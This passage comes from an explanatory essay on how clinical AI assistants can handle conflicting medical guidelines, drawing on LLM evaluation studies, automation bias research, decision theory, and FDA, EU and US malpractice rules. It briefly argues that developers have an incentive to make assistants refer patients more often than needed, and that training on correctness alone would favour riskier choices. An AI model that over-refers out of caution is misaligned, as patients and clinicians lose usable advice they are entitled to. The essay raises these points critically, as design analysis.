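Such patients are common in British general practice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find medication problems and propose solutions. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. An experienced clinician then checked each review.

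The model flagged every patient in whom the clinician found a problem, and correctly reported no problem for 83% of the others. But it got all the problems and the solution right for only 46.9% of patients. The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, so this figure would probably be higher for typical patients. The perfect detection rate may overstate the model's performance, because the clinician was marking the model's answers and could have overlooked the same problems it missed.

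Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures by cause. Failures to account for context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. These contextual failures included overconfidence when the facts were uncertain, misunderstanding how the health service works, and applying a standard guideline without adjusting it for the patient. The model had no access to NICE guidelines or the BNF during the test, but retrieving them might not have helped much, since missing facts caused so few of the failures.

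The records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but no free-text notes, so they left out much of the context. For the Norwegian GP's patient, whose heart rate fell too low on a beta-blocker, such a record might show heart failure and a cancelled prescription but not why it was cancelled. A model applying the heart failure guideline could then easily recommend restarting the drug. A doctor who had met the patient would see the mistake at once, but a locum might not.

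Doctors' past decisions can't easily fill this gap. The researchers looked at earlier medication reviews in the same database and found that doctors had changed patients' drugs within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that recorded a problem and 30.2% of those that didn't. A developer who treated those changes as the right answers would train or test the model on labels that are close to noise.

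### When the advice is wrong

A clinician who doesn't notice a model's mistake can't protect the patient from it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

How often experts give up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice depends on which cases researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake in 29, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't change how often they yielded to wrong advice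 but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often a correct expert yielded to wrong advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. They then showed the physicians an answer from CORA, a language model with retrieval, along with the sources it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

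In 48 cases, however, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctor switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them (35%), or only 2% of all 736 decisions. Whether the doctor thought the citations supported CORA made a large difference.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the doctor was wrong: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
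| CORA was wrong and the doctor was right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The citations may not have caused the doctors to give way, because the researchers didn't assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The second row also covers only 48 cases. Still, checking the source is the natural way to test an answer, and it was usually a good guide. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated a citation thought it supported the answer, compared with 66% where they didn't.

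Guideline conflicts make this check less reliable, because a recommendation can be wrong for the patient and still have a genuine source. A doctor who checked a suggestion of ibuprofen for the woman's knee against the arthritis guideline would find that it does recommend an NSAID. Chanda and colleagues displayed the sources that CORA cited for its own answer, but didn't test whether a source that disagreed with CORA would have helped more doctors keep the right answer.

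## How an AI assistant should respond when guidelines disagree

An assistant that detects a conflict can respond in one of five ways, none of which suits every conflict. It can follow a fixed ranking of sources, show every recommendation with its source, choose one and state the case against it, ask for a missing fact or the patient's goal, or refer the decision to someone else.

### Following a fixed order of sources

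A hospital can give its assistant a written order of priority, such as national guidelines before foreign ones, current editions before old ones, and rules for a narrower group before general rules. Two doctors who ask about the same patient should then get the same answer, and an auditor can check it against the written order. This works well for direct conflicts caused by an old edition or a foreign guideline, and for most subgroup conflicts.

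Choosing between guidelines by fixed rules works badly for overlap conflicts. The arthritis and heart failure guidelines for the woman with the painful knee may both be national and current, so rules based on country or date wouldn't settle the conflict. The hospital could rank heart failure above arthritis, but a fixed ranking of diseases would be wrong for some patients. The rules can also conflict with each other. For example, "newest first" might select a recent general guideline over an older one written for the patient's exact combination of diseases.

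Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, object to treating guidelines as the truth. They argue that guidelines are coarse summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. The medical language models they surveyed had trained on guidelines and publications but not on records linking patients' treatments to outcomes. They want medical AI to eventually help write guidelines, not only read them. An assistant used today still needs some way to choose between conflicting guidelines, but their objection is a good reason not to treat the highest-ranked one as proof.

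### Showing every recommendation with its origin

When two current guidelines from reputable bodies directly conflict, the assistant can show each recommendation with its publisher, its date and the patients it covers. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) gives an example from breast cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel of experts, advises that women without a raised risk don't need a mammogram more than once every two years. In Hall's example, the American Cancer Society recommends one every year. A woman who would rather have extra tests than risk a late diagnosis might reasonably choose the yearly schedule, but she can't make that choice if the assistant mentions only one schedule.

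The drawback of showing every guideline is that the doctor still has to resolve the conflict, perhaps during a ten-minute appointment. Language models already tend to list both sides of a disagreement without reaching a conclusion, and an instruction to show everything would encourage this. A list can also look complete when it isn't. If the search missed the kidney guideline, the doctor might assume that the two sources shown were the only ones, so the assistant should state which of the patient's conditions it searched for.

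### Committing to one and stating the case against it

For the woman with arthritis, heart failure and kidney disease, the assistant could advise against an NSAID tablet and suggest another treatment for her knee, such as supervised exercise. It would also say that her arthritis guideline recommends an NSAID, and explain why the risks to her heart and kidneys outweigh that recommendation. This gives the doctor a usable answer and the information needed to reject it. The approach suits overlap conflicts in which one possible harm is much worse than the other, and direct conflicts in which one side has clearly better evidence.

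A busy doctor may read the recommendation and skip the rest, as could happen with ROAD2H's separate tab for interactions. The assistant should therefore state the case against a recommendation briefly and right beside it. Even then, some doctors will follow the assistant because it sounds sure, and nobody has yet shown that stating an objection prevents this when guidelines conflict.

### Asking for the missing fact or the patient's goal

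Many conflicts between guidelines for coexisting conditions depend on a fact the assistant doesn't have. For example, asking about nerve damage could have settled the conflicting exercise advice for Boyd and colleagues' hypothetical patient. A recent kidney test can settle a conflict over a threshold. In other cases, the assistant needs to know the patient's goals, such as whether they care more about living longer or walking without pain.

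Questions take time, though, and the doctor or patient may not know the answers. An assistant should ask only when the answer could change its advice. If the woman's kidney disease and heart failure already rule out an NSAID, asking whether she has ever had a stomach ulcer would not change that decision.

### Referring the decision

Referral to a clinician is most justified when both treatments could cause serious harm and the available facts don't favour either. A clinician can examine the patient, discuss the choice and take responsibility for it. This argument applies mainly to severe overlap conflicts, because in a direct conflict a specialist may have only the same two documents to consult.

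But referral can also avoid the question. The Irish GP whose patient already had advice from three specialists didn't need a fourth opinion about one organ, and a nurse-midwife in Zanzibar may have nobody to ask. A useful referral should state the two conflicting recommendations and the decision somebody has to make, and include safe advice for the meantime.

### An example with invented numbers

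Whether the assistant should commit to an answer or refer the case depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on which answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a different patient has severe joint pain, and an old note in her record mentions possible heart failure that nobody followed up. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that she doesn't have it. All the numbers here are invented, and the harms are in arbitrary units.

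| Choice | Chance it is right | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: give an NSAID | 0.8 (she has no heart failure) | 100 (an emergency hospital admission) | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| B: withhold the NSAID | 0.2 (she has heart failure) | 10 (needless pain) | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Refer her | – | – | 5 (the delay and the appointment) |

The expected loss is the average loss if the assistant made the same choice for many such patients. Option A is four times as likely to be right as option B, yet it has the highest expected loss of the three choices. An assistant trained on a test that rewards only correct answers would learn to choose option A.

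The general rule is to work out the expected loss of each treatment, take the lowest, and refer the patient if referral costs less. It comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories and may decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear one, and set out the best-known version in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If every mistake costs *c* and every referral costs *r*, the program should answer only when the probability that its best answer is right is at least

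1 − *r*/*c*

If any mistake has a loss of 100 and a referral has a loss of 5, the program would need to be 95% sure. The patient with joint pain needs the fuller rule because the two possible mistakes in her case have different losses. If *p* is the chance that she doesn't have heart failure, giving the drug has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*) and withholding it has one of 10 × *p*. Referral is the best choice when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95. The assistant should advise withholding the drug below that range and giving it above that range.

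Quickly getting the missing information may be better than any of these options. If an existing heart scan would settle the question and the penalty for finding it is only 1, the assistant should ask for the scan first.

### When referral is slow or unavailable

Suppose each week of waiting adds 1 to the loss from referral, because the patient remains in pain. After three weeks the total is 8, the same as for withholding the drug. If the wait is longer, the assistant should advise the doctor to withhold the NSAID and treat the pain another way. Once the loss from referral exceeds about 9.1, referral is never the best choice, because at any probability of heart failure either giving or withholding the drug has a lower expected loss.

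If no referral is possible, option B is better than option A, with an expected loss of 8 compared with 20. The choice that looks cautious isn't always better, because withholding a drug in an emergency may be a dangerous mistake. If the loss from that mistake were 50 instead of 10, option B's expected loss would be 40, and the assistant should recommend option A.

The calculation also assumes that the specialist always makes the right decision. If the specialist's mistakes added an average loss of 4, the total for an immediate referral would be 9 and option B would again be better. The assistant's probabilities also have to be accurate, so that when it estimates 80% it is right about 80% of the time. An overconfident assistant would refer too few patients.

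Developers can apply the same reasoning without exact figures. Ren chose between two language models of the same size for the midwives' assistant. The more helpful one made some dangerous errors, so Ren chose the other, which follows its sources more closely.

### Who may set the priorities

Someone has to decide that an emergency admission is ten times as bad as needless pain. If the patient with joint pain rated needless pain at 30, withholding the drug would have an expected loss of 24, compared with 20 for giving it. If no referral were available, the NSAID would then be the better choice, even though her heart condition would be the same.

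The developer has to make some of these decisions, such as which documents the assistant searches and what it does by default. But the developer knows the least about the patient and has its own interests. A company that is blamed for harmful answers but pays nothing for unnecessary referrals has a reason to make its assistant refer patients too often. Developers should at least publish their defaults and let hospitals change them.

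Hospitals are well placed to choose the local guideline and remove old editions. Penda Health partly did this when it wrote local guidance into its assistant's instructions. Hospitals also know whether a referral takes two days or three months. But because they have budgets, they might be tempted to rank a cheaper treatment above a better one. Guideline bodies have the expertise to compare common harms, and could publish priorities for common pairs of conditions, such as arthritis and heart failure. Canada's experience suggests this takes years and that specialist groups guard their own recommendations.

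When a decision concerns one particular person, the patient should decide how much risk to accept for less pain, because they have to live with the result, while the clinician decides which options are medically acceptable. Software takes that judgement away from the clinician if it always applies the patient's preference first, as Čyras and Oliveira's method does, and it leaves the patient without a choice if it applies only the hospital's ranking.

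This division suggests that developers and hospitals should set priorities among documents, and guideline bodies should propose default priorities among common harms, which patients and clinicians should be able to override. In an emergency, the assistant may have to use those defaults, which is a strong reason to agree on them beforehand.

### US rules on single recommendations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, US law has excluded certain decision-support programs from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. FDA reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can use it to predict when FDA will intervene.

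A program has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The third condition affects how an assistant can respond to a conflict. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for developers (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains that a program can list treatments and rank them by priority, but it fails the condition if it gives one specific treatment instruction. However, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program otherwise qualifies.

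The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA doesn't define how a developer should judge what is clinically appropriate. None of the agency's examples involves guidelines that disagree. In a direct conflict, such as the one over mammograms, a developer would struggle to argue that only one option is appropriate when a respected body recommends the other. In the overlap conflict over NSAIDs, the developer could argue that withholding the tablets is the only appropriate option for a woman with heart failure and kidney disease. A ranked list with reasons carries less legal risk in both cases. An assistant that gives only one answer is legal, but FDA may regulate it as a device.

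### US rules on sources and independent review

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the program identify its sources, including the date or version of any clinical guideline. The program should explain how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and point out any missing data. It should put the most important information first to avoid overloading the clinician. Showing both sides of a conflict between guidelines fits these recommendations well, and an answer with no source would fall short of them.

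One of FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression by how well they worked in clinical studies. It fails FDA's conditions because it doesn't provide the full studies, identify those closest to the patient, or show the warnings and contraindications on the drugs' labels. FDA also expects recommendations to rest on inputs that don't omit "material information". A guideline that gives the opposite advice for the same patient seems material, but FDA hasn't said so. In another example, FDA accepts as decision support a program that reads the type of arthritis in a patient's record and ranks treatments for it, provided the program meets the other conditions. Such a program could rank an NSAID first for a woman with heart failure unless it also checked her other diagnoses.

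FDA considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning and more likely to show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It therefore treats programs for urgent decisions as devices. For example, software that directs patients with long-standing back pain to a single care pathway can avoid enforcement, but the same software for back pain after an accident can't. In the expected-loss example, the assistant is most likely to need FDA approval or clearance when there is no time for a referral.

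Software that advises patients or their carers doesn't qualify for the exclusion, although FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering stricter controls on generative AI for patients because they may be less able to notice a mistake.

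### What FDA may do about generative AI

That idea appears in FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which includes language models. The paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how serious the results of a wrong output would be. By these criteria, displaying two guidelines would probably count as less risky than choosing between them, although a list that leaves out the important guideline could do as much harm as a bad choice. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the company that makes the finished device would have to evaluate it, even if another company supplied the underlying model.

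FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes nothing for now. FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing health providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so doctors who ask a language model about conflicting guidelines are using a tool that FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

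### The European position

The European Union relies less on whether a clinician can review the advice. Under its 2017 medical device regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally at least a class IIa device, which an outside body must assess. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An assistant that recommends a drug for a particular patient would normally fall under this rule even if it listed several options and cited every source.

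The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. A political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that medical devices that use AI can fall into this category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that companies will therefore probably have to comply with both the AI Act and device law.

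The high-risk duties include human oversight. People who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. An assistant that hid a conflicting guideline would make that oversight harder, although the Act doesn't discuss conflicting guidelines. These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the provisional deal, the deadline for medical devices is 2 August 2028.

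### How US courts use guidelines

When a patient sued a doctor for negligence, US courts traditionally decided whether the doctor's care was good enough by comparing it with what doctors customarily did. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, notes that many states have abandoned this test and others ignore it in practice.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" that summarise areas of law and often influence courts. Its first restatement on medical malpractice, approved in 2024, defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar professionals regard as competent in similar circumstances. The restatement isn't law until courts adopt it, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* predicts that states will do so at different times and to different degrees.

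Under section 6(b) of the restatement, a doctor who followed a "relevant and authoritative" guideline can cite it in defense against the patient's claim, and that evidence may be enough for a jury to find that the care was acceptable. The evidence isn't conclusive, and the patient can still challenge the guideline or call an expert to dispute it. The doctor will often also need an expert to explain how the guideline applies to the case.

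Hall, who helped write the restatement, gives an example using the two mammogram guidelines. A doctor tells a low-risk patient that she doesn't need yearly screening. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns she has advanced breast cancer. If she sues with an expert who favours yearly tests, the doctor can get the case to a jury by relying on the Task Force's two-year recommendation, even without an expert witness. But if the patient has no expert and shows only that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly tests, her claim fails.

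The rule treats the two sides differently because the patient has to prove that the doctor's care met no acceptable standard. Following one acceptable approach is therefore good evidence for the doctor, while departing from one proves little, since other approaches may also be acceptable. Guidelines also often describe ideal care, but the law requires only competent care. Hall compares this with drug labels. Following the label is evidence of proper care, but doctors often have good reasons to prescribe drugs for unlisted uses.

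In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025) oppose the rule, arguing that it is unfair to patients, that many guidelines are biased or contradict one another, and that no court has ever accepted a guideline as the standard of care. They cite a 1992 warning that competing guidelines could turn the "battle of experts" into a "battle of guidelines". Hall replies that experts chosen by lawyers have the same faults, often with less evidence behind them. He also cites a 2008 appeal decision that gave weight to a Medicare payment rule. But the doctor's side lost that case on other grounds, and according to the restatement's own notes, section 6(b) rests more on general principles than on decided cases.

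### What this means when guidelines differ

Under the restatement, a direct conflict between guidelines can help the doctor. If two authoritative bodies give opposite advice for the same patient, each recommendation may be acceptable, and the doctor can usually defend following either one. This doesn't remove the fear of blame that many doctors describe, because a jury may still disagree. In one trial mentioned in Hall's article, a jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a blood test for prostate cancer.

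Guidelines protect doctors less in an overlap conflict. Suppose a doctor gives ibuprofen to the woman with the painful knee, and she is hospitalized with worse heart failure. The doctor could point to the arthritis guideline, but the woman's lawyer would say it wasn't relevant because it didn't consider people who also have heart failure. The doctor would then need an expert to explain why the drug was reasonable for her. The heart failure guideline would be much easier to rely on, though it wouldn't excuse leaving her pain untreated.

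The assistant's advice is not a guideline, so citing it alone probably wouldn't satisfy section 6(b). The doctor would have to identify the guideline behind the advice and show that it applied to the patient, which is difficult if the assistant never named one. A record that includes both guidelines and the reason for the choice would help a doctor who had weighed them carefully. The same record could help the patient if the doctor ignored the assistant's clear warning about her heart without giving a reason.
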